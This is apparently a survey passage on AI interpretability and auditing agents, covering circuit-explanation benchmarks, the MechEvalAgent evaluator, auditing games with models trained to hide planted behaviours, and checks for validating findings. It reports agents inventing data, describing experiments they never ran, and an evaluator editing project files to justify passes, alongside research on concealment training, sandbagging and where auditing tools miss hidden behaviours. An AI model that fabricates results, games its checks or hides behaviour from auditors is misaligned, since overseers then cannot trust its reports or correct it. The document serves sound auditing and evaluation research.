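A benchmark can avoid published answers by using circuits that researchers built. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small models that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. The programs specify what each of the 163 circuit components should do. Khan and colleagues left out the Mary and John circuit, which was also available, because agents might remember it.

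Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a function for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test fails, HyVE can try up to two more proposals. It then gives each component one of five role labels and a written description, and works out what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues had two language models score the written answers and kept the lower score.

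| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| Correct task descriptions without causal tests | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| Correct component descriptions in a Llama circuit | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the causal tests lowered the scores, but the agents could still get most of the task descriptions right. One reason is that every agent saw five examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs. If the input (2, 4, 6) gives (6, 12, 18), an agent might work out, without looking inside the model, that it multiplies each number by the length of the list.

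The role labels may also be partly guessable from component type. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 MLPs. Two of the five roles, "aggregator" and "router", cover 43 components in total, and the other three cover 120. If those 43 are the attention components, a rule that labels every attention component "aggregator" and every MLP "mapper" would be right 64% of the time (104 of 163).

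Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits, without making it follow HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but tested a causal claim on only 15 circuits. On 12 others it only observed the model, and on the last four it never loaded the model. Nobody could have told from the final task descriptions alone that it hadn't investigated those four.

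An agent can score well on a benchmark of small models and still fail to explain most of a circuit in a model with ordinary training. Gemini had the best description scores on the small models but explained only one of the ten components correctly in the Llama circuit, which adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The study that identified this circuit came out after the agents' reported training cutoffs. Gemini often treated components whose output resembled the right answer as causes of that answer, even when interventions showed little effect. This evidence comes from only one circuit.

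When the stronger models failed on the benchmark, the cause was more often an experiment that didn't test the whole hypothesis, or code that didn't work, than a baseless first guess. On a sample of 17 components, nearly all of their hypotheses followed from what they had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude.

### Failures in everyday research

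An agent studying a model that no one has explained has no answer to recall, but it can still write a convincing report without evidence to support it. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for interpretability research. Research has no equivalent of the tests that show whether a program works, and Goodfire found that its agents were biased towards optimism.

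Some agents took shortcuts. For instance, an agent that couldn't download a dataset might invent data showing the trend it expected and plot that instead. Others presented weak results as successes, for example by emphasizing the one input in a hundred that worked. Agents also accepted implausibly good results, such as 100% accuracies caused by a bug.

Goodfire's agents have also made useful findings. One agent, given an open-ended request to find interesting features in a model of DNA, found a feature that was active on genes for ribosomal RNA. This is another match to a published result, since Goodfire's researchers had already reported the feature in a paper. But the agent's figure compared the feature's activity with the known positions of those genes, so readers can check the claim whether or not the agent remembered the paper.

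### Rerunning the research

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to check whether a piece of interpretability research supports its own conclusions. It reads the plan, code, data and report, and also runs the code. Separate agents check three things:

- Coherence: whether the work follows its plan, and whether the results support the conclusions.
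- Reproducibility: whether the code runs and does what the researchers described, and whether a new session of the same model gets matching results without seeing the original report.
- Generalizability: whether the findings hold for at least one new example and one other model, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

MechEvalAgent evaluated 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known work and ten addressing open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers wrote the other ten. MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of the projects and at least one coherence failure in 80%. Many failures were minor, such as repeated code or missing error bars, but some undermined the projects' conclusions.

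In one project, an agent tried to replicate the circuit for Mary and John. It concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit scored −4.2% on the agent's own test, where a circuit that fully explained the model's preference for the right name would score about 100%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published result. In another project, switching off the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as switching off random components. The report on a third project gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's predictions and the model's, but didn't mention that this came from only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got a higher correlation, 0.72, on the full dataset, but the report had still misdescribed the experiment.

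Some agents describe experiments they never ran. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an earlier version of the project, Tan (2025) reported that agents claimed to have switched off components that their code never switched off. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list it had been given. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) argues that agents know terms such as "ablation" and "causality" but often don't know what procedures they involve. The human projects had problems too. One repository lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

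Human experts checked the same projects with the same lists, and Bai and colleagues measured how often each version of the evaluator agreed with them:

| | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MechEvalAgent | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Reads only the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| Reads everything but can't run code | Not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |

These agreement rates are less impressive than they sound, because an evaluator that passed everything would also have agreed with the experts about 85% of the time. The experts found 87 failures, or about three among the roughly 20 checks on each project. The versions that couldn't run code did badly largely because they marked too many projects as failing.

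The full system caught 67 of the experts' 87 failures and reported 51 others that the experts had not reported. Running the code clearly helped in some cases. One expert criticized an agent for switching to a different model without a reason, but the code showed that the agent switched only when the first model failed to load. Other disagreements were about definitions, such as when repeated code counts as redundant, so not all 51 are clear mistakes. The experts gave the evaluator's judgements an average of at least 4.7 out of 5 in each category. But there were only three experts, all authors of the paper, and they could see the evaluator's reasons when they rated its judgements.

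### When the evaluator is also an agent

MechEvalAgent had some of the faults it was supposed to detect. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, though its instructions forbade this. It tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to use any ambiguity in the checklist as a reason to pass a project. When told to rerun code exactly, it occasionally changed the code without saying so.

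Bai and colleagues restricted the agent's access to files, tracked every change and had a separate agent check the replications. They also ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if all three runs passed it. This rule helps when an evaluator misses failures by chance. If it misses a certain failure half the time, independently in each run, all three runs will miss it only one time in eight. But agreement between runs doesn't rule out a consistent error, just as it doesn't for repeated answers from an activation oracle.

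The research agents and MechEvalAgent both ran on Claude Code, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. A new session of the same model starts without the first session's conclusions, but the model was trained on the same data. Goodfire recommends having a different model criticize the work, and gives an example in which GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4. This should catch more errors, but Claude and GPT-5 had both memorized the circuit for Mary and John, so using another company's model doesn't guarantee an independent check.

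Tan acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. Still, they don't have to trust all its verdicts equally. When it fails a project, it usually cites a specific number or line of code, which a person can check in minutes. A pass is much harder to check, because a person would have to repeat the whole evaluation to find what it missed.

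## How often do auditing agents identify a hidden behaviour?

In published tests, auditing agents have identified hidden behaviours in between about one in eight and nearly three in five runs. The rate depends heavily on how researchers trained the target model and what they accept as a correct answer, so we can't use these figures to predict how well an agent would do on a new model.

### The auditing game

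In these tests, called auditing games, one team trains a model to have a problem and usually to conceal it. A human team or an agent then investigates the model without knowing what the problem is, and the organizers compare the investigator's report with the planted problem.

The best-known target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models. Some of the biases it acts on could hurt people, such as a reluctance to recommend seeing a doctor. To succeed, an auditor has to identify the goal behind this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that tried did so.

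In 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent that could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often fixated on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine the findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

Pooling investigations gives the auditor more chances to find the answer, but the outer agent still has to pick it out from the wrong ones, and could instead choose a mistake that is more common or more convincing. If ten investigations each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But investigations by copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, since they may all get stuck on the same early idea.

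Anthropic tested two other agents on easier or less complete versions of the task. One writes tests for a behaviour a researcher has already described, and 88% of its runs produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many other suspicious transcripts, which a person had to review.

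### Finding the goal without the training data

In 2025, the investigator did well with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents about the Oxford paper from the target's training data, but failed with an SAE trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the first SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. An auditor of a real model may find no such documents, because a hidden goal could emerge from many pieces of training data that never state it.

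They therefore trained an SAE and an NLA only on general text and chose an auditing agent that didn't know about the paper that introduced the game. Without the training data, agents with the NLA found the goal in 12% to 15% of runs, while agents with other interpretability tools found it in less than 3%.

The SAE didn't reliably help the agents in any version of the experiment. It had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea that reward models have biases. The NLA helped mainly by supplying that idea. It helped the agents connect a bias they had already seen to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

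The verbalizer may have drawn this idea from its own weights rather than from the target's activations. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford paper. One result suggests that the activations did matter. An NLA for a later layer started with the same information and often mentioned individual biases, but it didn't produce the terms about reward models. If the verbalizer had relied only on its weights, the choice of layer should have made less difference. Either source could give an auditor a useful lead, but only the activations would show what the target was representing at that moment.

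Access to more training data sometimes made the agents perform worse. Agents that could search only the first stage, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the stages. Agents with full access tended to assume that misalignment came from the later stages, so they spent their time searching those. With only the first stage available, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA didn't help in that case and was almost a distraction.

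### The 56 models of AuditBench

A tool that works on one target model may not work on another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* with many targets. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one model flatters every user, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a third inserts hidden messages about AI welfare when the context suggests it is writing training data for other models.

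Each behaviour was planted in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model was trained on 6,000 conversations in which a version of Claude Sonnet had been instructed to act out the behaviour. Half of these started from scenarios related to the behaviour and the other half from ordinary openings. In synthetic document training, the model was trained on about 40,000 invented documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, which supposedly had the behaviour. At test time, the system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4.

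Models trained this way often confess when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts to about 9%. The researchers then used two kinds of training to stop the confessions. Both started with an automated interrogator that tried to trick the target model into admitting its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), another model removed any admissions from the answers, and the target learned to imitate the edited answers. KTO, a form of preference training, also gave the target the confessing answers as examples of what not to write.

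Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of suppressing confessions produced four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total. The auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, which made 896 runs per set. Even with the basic setup, results varied widely between behaviours. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond showed up in nearly every conversation, so the agent usually noticed them just by chatting, but a behaviour with a narrow trigger might never appear.

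### Which tools helped

The agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, was black-box, meaning it used only the target's input and output text. White-box tools, such as SAEs and activation oracles, use the target's internal state.

The most successful black-box tools were "scaffolded", which means that another model did much of the work of using them. The agent could give a hint about what to explore, and Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote 20 or 100 test scenarios, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. There were three such tools:

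- Prefilling writes the first few words of the target's answer, for example the start of a supposedly private note about its real goal.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's side of a conversation.
- Text completion asks the target to continue a plain document, such as an internal memo, outside its usual role as an assistant.

User sampling made a large difference for a target that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, because it had no particular reason to claim to work at Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the target had to invent users, some of them introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. On targets with SFT against confession, it identified the behaviour in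 15 of 16 runs for the target trained on documents and 14 of 16 for the one trained on transcripts.

White-box tools also helped in some cases. One target expresses scepticism about AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation. On a version trained on documents and given SFT against confession, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting with the target. It succeeded in eight runs with a list of active SAE features about governance and regulation, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, neither of which uses the target's internal state. Overall, even the best white-box results were below those of the scaffolded black-box tools.

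A bad tool could also make the agent perform worse than it would with no tool. Even on models trained on documents and given SFT, which were otherwise easy to audit, the agent with honesty steering scored 11 percentage points below the agent that could only chat.

The target's training mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given SFT, but 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and given KTO. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and none beat chatting by more than 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool on these models, that is a difference of about five runs, which could easily be luck. Developers whose models resemble this group have little reason to expect any of these tools to help.

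Black-box tools may not always have the advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a separate auditing game, auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. A black-box search relies on visible signs of the target's behaviour, and a model that underperforms convincingly may look like one that can't do the task.

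### When an agent has the evidence but misses the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the auditing agent. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a description of the hidden behaviour and judged whether each of a tool's outputs would help an auditor find it. Tools that did well here often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

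First, agents don't use good tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had the ordinary version of text completion, it never used the tool. The agent with this version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out in document-trained models. Both versions rely on the target's ability to continue a document, so most of the difference came from having another model write many varied prompts. Agents also wasted prefilling by starting the target's answer with words it would probably have written anyway.

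Noisy evidence can also distract agents from a search that would have worked. One tool gave the agent results from Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for holding automated test conversations with a model. The researchers ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios three times on each target, had Claude Sonnet 4 score the conversations, and gave the agent summaries of the 50 strangest and most worrying. Most of the scenarios give the target a chance to commit sabotage, which has little to do with the behaviours in *AuditBench*.

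Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. Agents without the summaries almost never considered these ideas. Agents with the summaries found some behaviours that Petri had revealed but missed others that they would normally have found by chatting with the target. On document-trained models with SFT, Petri lowered the success rate by five percentage points. The problem was that the transcripts, though real, contained information about sabotage when the agent needed to learn about something else.

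The last cause is that recognizing evidence for a known behaviour is easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. One target writes code that returns the expected answers to specific tests and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool listed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which makes sense to anyone who knows what the target does. The agents saw the feature and asked general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check for answers written to fit the tests. Another target becomes more and more peppy over the course of a conversation. Petri's summaries plainly described the growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

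The gap exists partly because the judge who scored the tools already knew the hidden behaviour. Such a judge can find a clue obvious when it would mean little to an auditor choosing among hundreds of possible explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues intended this test to separate the quality of a tool's evidence from the difficulty of forming a hypothesis, and it is useful for that. But a high score means only that somebody who already knew the behaviour could have spotted it in the tool's output.

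Better agents may close some of the gap. *AuditBench*'s agent was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents become more capable. A stronger agent might use text completion more often and design better prompts for it. It would still have to decide which observations to pursue, since many are true but irrelevant.

### What counts as a correct answer

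The games differ in their rules, so their success rates aren't directly comparable:

| Test | Targets | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator, 2025 | One model with a hidden goal | The report identifies the goal | 13%, or 42% with pooling |
| Agent with an NLA and no training data | The same model | The report shows that the target knows its habits exploit documented biases of reward models | 12–15% |
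| *AuditBench*, chat only | 56 models with 14 behaviours | Any one of up to ten predictions matches | 35.5% |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | The same 56 models | Any one of up to ten predictions matches | 58.0% |

*AuditBench*'s rule is generous, and the agent's instructions encourage it to use nearly all of its ten predictions if it has some evidence for each. If every report listed ten candidates and at most one matched, only about 6% of the listed behaviours would be the planted one, even with the best tool (0.58 / 10). Some of the others might be unwanted behaviours that Llama already had, since Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove them. An auditor of a new model would need to investigate all ten to find out which were real.

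An agent might also succeed with generic guesses. If it submitted the same list for every target without asking any questions, and the grader accepted flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users emotionally attached as correct predictions, it would succeed on 12 of the 56 models, or 21%. That is close to the 22.2% average on the models that were hardest to audit. A success rate near 20% is therefore impressive only if it includes behaviours that nobody would think to put on such a list, though this doesn't show that the agents were guessing. The three behaviours are also among the easiest to find by chatting. If the chat-only agent found them every time, its success rate on the other 11 behaviours would be only about 18%.

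In *AuditBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the agent by comparing all of its predictions with the true behaviour and deciding whether any of them strongly implies it. The grader is told to reject vague answers, so a prediction such as "the model is biased" should fail. But it only checks whether the agent named the behaviour, so a lucky guess counts as much as a conclusion supported by experiments. The agent is told to provide quotations and similar prompts that didn't trigger the behaviour, and a stricter grader could require these too.

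Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed their rubric in a way that probably helped the NLA. The 2025 rubric gave too little credit to reports that used the target's internal state, instead of its training data, to show that the target knew about the biases. They added a clause that counts this evidence, including cases where a habit is labelled as a reward-model bias in the internal state. This was reasonable, because an agent without the training data could otherwise do everything right and still fail. But the NLA was the tool most likely to produce such labels, and it also produces many false statements. The researchers already knew that the label was true in the game, but auditors would need independent evidence for it in a real audit.

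The researchers adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them on 22 reports, then used it unchanged for every run, so they couldn't keep changing it to favour one tool. Agreement on those 22 reports is a weak test of the grader because the rubric was adjusted to fit them. A new set of hand-graded reports would show how often the final version makes mistakes.

Knowledge of the hidden behaviours may also have helped in designing the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 models to tune the strength of the steering vectors and the filters for the SAE and logit lens tools. Those models cover six of the 14 behaviours and are included in the success rates over all 56 models. The tuning probably helped the white-box tools more than it hurt them, so it doesn't explain why they did worse than the scaffolded ones. The scaffolded tools also had a small advantage, because their prompts included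 the clue that the behaviour isn't toxic but relates to more general worries about AI safety. An auditor of a new model wouldn't have that clue.

The instructions also tell the agent that the researchers have planted a behaviour, and all 56 models have one, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. Anthropic included two harmless models in a separate test, in which a person and an auditing agent had to pick out three saboteur models.

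### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Even with perfect grading, a game measures only how well an agent finds planted behaviours, and natural ones may be harder to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, a short period of training on data about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can leave obvious signs of the subject throughout the model.

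They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference between its activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

Translating δ into words often produced direct references to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages had nothing to do with it. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When a model trained on false facts about baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, adding δ to its activations made it write about cakes.

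Across 33 fine-tuned models, an auditing agent based on GPT-5 that had access to these results was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds that the changes to a model's weights are also concentrated, so keeping only their main direction can isolate the planted behaviour. An agent that finds a planted behaviour with these methods may be detecting traces of the narrow training, and a behaviour that developed during long and varied training might not leave such traces.

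Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. Every example in the fine-tuning data shares a subject, so the model learns to represent that subject all the time. When they removed the traces, the model got worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces, but sometimes the model also learned the intended behaviour less well.

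Sheshadri and colleagues accept that narrow training may make their targets easier to audit than models with more diffuse problems. None of the white-box tools in their main comparison subtracts the original model's activations, so they don't exploit the traces of this training as directly as Minder and colleagues did. But the black-box tools may exploit them too. User sampling worked on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers because the model generated users like those in its training data. Text completion worked especially well on models trained on documents. If narrow training makes a model repeat its training data when it leaves the assistant role, the scaffolded tools' lead could be smaller on models with ordinary training.

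Fine-tuning can also make a target unrealistic by damaging it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their first set of KTO models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote an invented reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the agent's transcripts. They traced the fault to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. On the worst model, the share of answers flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The corrected models they checked kept about 95% of Llama's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or wandered off the subject.

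Damage of this kind can make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied small models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a certain car. That training taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and some could no longer explain their decisions when asked. An auditor who questioned such a model would get no useful explanation, even though the model wasn't concealing anything.

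Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on the same rules using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The new models were better at conversation, and their written reasoning was harder to tell apart from the original model's. The researchers then tried nine interpretability tools on both sets. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation had recovered, the more useful the logit lens tended to become for working out the rule. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on those with higher scores for general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

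These are correlations in models with one or two billion parameters, and the clearest ones involve a single tool. But they complicate the claim that planted behaviours are always easier to find. Narrow training may leave a trace that helps one tool and cause damage that hinders another, so a game could rank the tools in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues recommend moving the fine-tuned model part of the way back towards the original by averaging their weights:

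W = (1 − q) × W before fine-tuning + q × W after fine-tuning

At q = 1, the model has the full planted behaviour and all the side effects, and at q = 0 it has neither. A value in between can keep most of the behaviour while restoring some of the model's other abilities, but researchers have to check that the behaviour is still there.

Sheshadri and colleagues test each tool on targets trained in several different ways, because nobody knows which of them future models will resemble. With the same 14 hidden behaviours, agents identified the behaviour about half the time in document-trained models with SFT, but less than a quarter of the time in transcript-trained models with KTO.

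## How should a finding be validated before an audit relies on it?

Auditors should treat a finding from an automated tool as a hypothesis and try to prove it wrong, preferably by means that don't depend on the same tool. They need several checks because each one catches a different error:

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| State the claim and what would refute it | A claim so vague that any result fits it |
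| Record every hypothesis, prompt and setting tried | A lucky result picked from many attempts |
| Rerun the code | Bugs, invented data and experiments that nobody ran |
| Compare with a baseline that can't see the model's internals | An explanation that anyone could guess from the transcript |
| Run shuffled and random-model controls | A method that gives the same answer whatever the model has learned |
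| Test on fresh data, with a scorer the tool was not tuned on | A fit to particular test items or to one scorer's habits |
| Predict the effect of an intervention, then carry it out | Something that is present in the model but doesn't affect its behaviour |
| Look for the same result with a method that fails in different ways | A mistake that the first tool makes consistently |
| Report how often the tool raises an alarm on clean models | A tool that finds problems everywhere |

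In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers investigated why the model answered English messages in Russian, why it misreported the result of a calculation, and whether it recognized tests without saying so.

### Stating a claim that can fail

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. An auditor could test the claim that the model took the user for a Russian speaker before any word in the message suggested it. It would count against this claim if signs of Russian appeared only after the word "vodka", or if the model replied in English once researchers changed the drink. The vaguer claim that the model "associated the message with Russia" is less useful because almost any result would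 fit it.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Such hypotheses are harder to write than they seem. Before experimenting on GPT-2, Munigety listed three possibilities for SAE features that respond to names: the model needs them for its answers, they contribute to its answers, or they have no effect. The list set out how to classify the result, but no result could have refuted it. The paper also announces five hypotheses but lists seven, and a dated public record would explain the discrepancy.

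Preregistration creates such a record, because researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it, but some researchers do it anyway. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) studied a geometric property of SAE features in Gemma, and the researchers fixed their analysis and decision rule before looking at the measurements. The result was the opposite of their prediction, and fixing these first gives readers less reason to suspect that they adjusted the analysis until something surprising appeared.

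*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that language models keep during pretraining, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers had also named seven outcomes that would refute groups of predictions, and two of those outcomes occurred. An audit report could use the same format to make failed predictions as visible as successful ones.

When auditors get a hunch from reading a tool's output, it is too late to preregister the hunch itself, but they can still write down what it predicts about transcripts they haven't read yet.

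### Counting the attempts

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, an older language model, using randomized weights. Some directions in the random model's activations had a statistically significant correlation with whether a film review was positive.

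The same thing can happen in an audit. If an auditor tests 40 false hypotheses, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 40 = 0.00125). To apply it, the auditor has to know about all 40 tests, not just the one in the report.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists other choices that can produce a desired result, including the model, the prompt wording, the sampling settings and which results to report. An auditing agent can try hundreds of combinations overnight, so the software should log every attempt instead of leaving the agent to describe them afterwards.

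### Ruling out simpler explanations

Tests with MechEvalAgent showed that agents sometimes describe experiments they never ran, so auditors should first rerun the code. Auditors should then check whether someone without access to the model's internals could have reached the same conclusion.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd responses to ordinary prompts and looks for the cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model, because the error appeared in only one of 30 answers after CHIVE changed them to "a" and "b".

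The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions for either target model. They didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't change the result.

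The tools affected individual predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they misled Opus or left out what mattered. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The NLA's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they show up as ideas that are absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt.

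They also looked back at four case studies from the NLA paper, including the replies in Russian and the misreported calculation. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The explanations may still be right, but the NLA may not have been necessary to find them. Three of the four researchers had worked on the NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to play down its results.

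For random and shuffled controls, an auditor repeats the whole analysis with random weights or shuffled labels and checks whether the "finding" is still there. If the real result beats all of B control runs, the p-value is:

p = 1 / (B + 1)

Twenty control runs are therefore enough to get a p-value below 0.05 (1/21 ≈ 0.048). An auditor who has tested 40 hypotheses and applies the Bonferroni correction would need 799 runs.

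For a circuit, a natural control is a random circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against random ones and also set three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
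- Minimality: the circuit has no connection that matters as little as one added at random.

Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, one passed two tests and another passed one. The circuits for the sentence about Mary and John and for picking a later year failed all three, but they still matched the full model better than random circuits that contained 90% of the full model's connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit, and half from the later-year circuit, with little loss.

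There is therefore good evidence that these circuits produce much of the behavior being studied, but not that they are the complete and smallest mechanism. Passing the tests for equivalence or independence is also limited evidence, because it means only that the test detected no clear difference or link. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss one.

### Fresh data and a second method

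A test on new data should check the same claim as the original test. When Munigety reworded the sentences about Mary and John, the most important attention head still restored about 96% of the model's preference for the right name. The SAE features remained active on the right names but had much less effect on the model's answers. An auditor who looked only at the features' activity would have thought the finding held up. If the tool was trained to score well with one scorer, the test should also use a different scorer.

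The case of the Russian reply shows how an intervention and a second method can strengthen a finding. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's testing), the NLA's text for the word "next" in "the next room" included "the text opens with Russian". For the word "sitting", it described a message in broken English, probably translated from Russian. Both words come before "vodka", and a language model reads from left to right, so "vodka" can't have influenced those activations. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

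They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the NLA's text mentioned the right language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the NLA was naming languages at random. But because the model switched languages in all five conversations, they don't show how often the NLA would mention a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English.

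The researchers suspected faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such data would learn to look for subtle signs of the user's "real" language. They later found data that matched this description.

The faulty training examples are the strongest evidence in the case, because they exist independently of the NLA's output. But finding them doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. A large training set contains many kinds of mistakes, so an auditor should ask how often a search based on a wrong hypothesis would also find a match. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the faulty data and see whether the switching stops.

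### The misreported calculation

In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a tool for running code. The correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The first analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers considered whether the model was deliberately deceiving the user.

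The NLA's text suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared at the reported answer but not before it, which counted against a plan to deceive. To check this explanation, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, and it contributed more to the output than the feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result.

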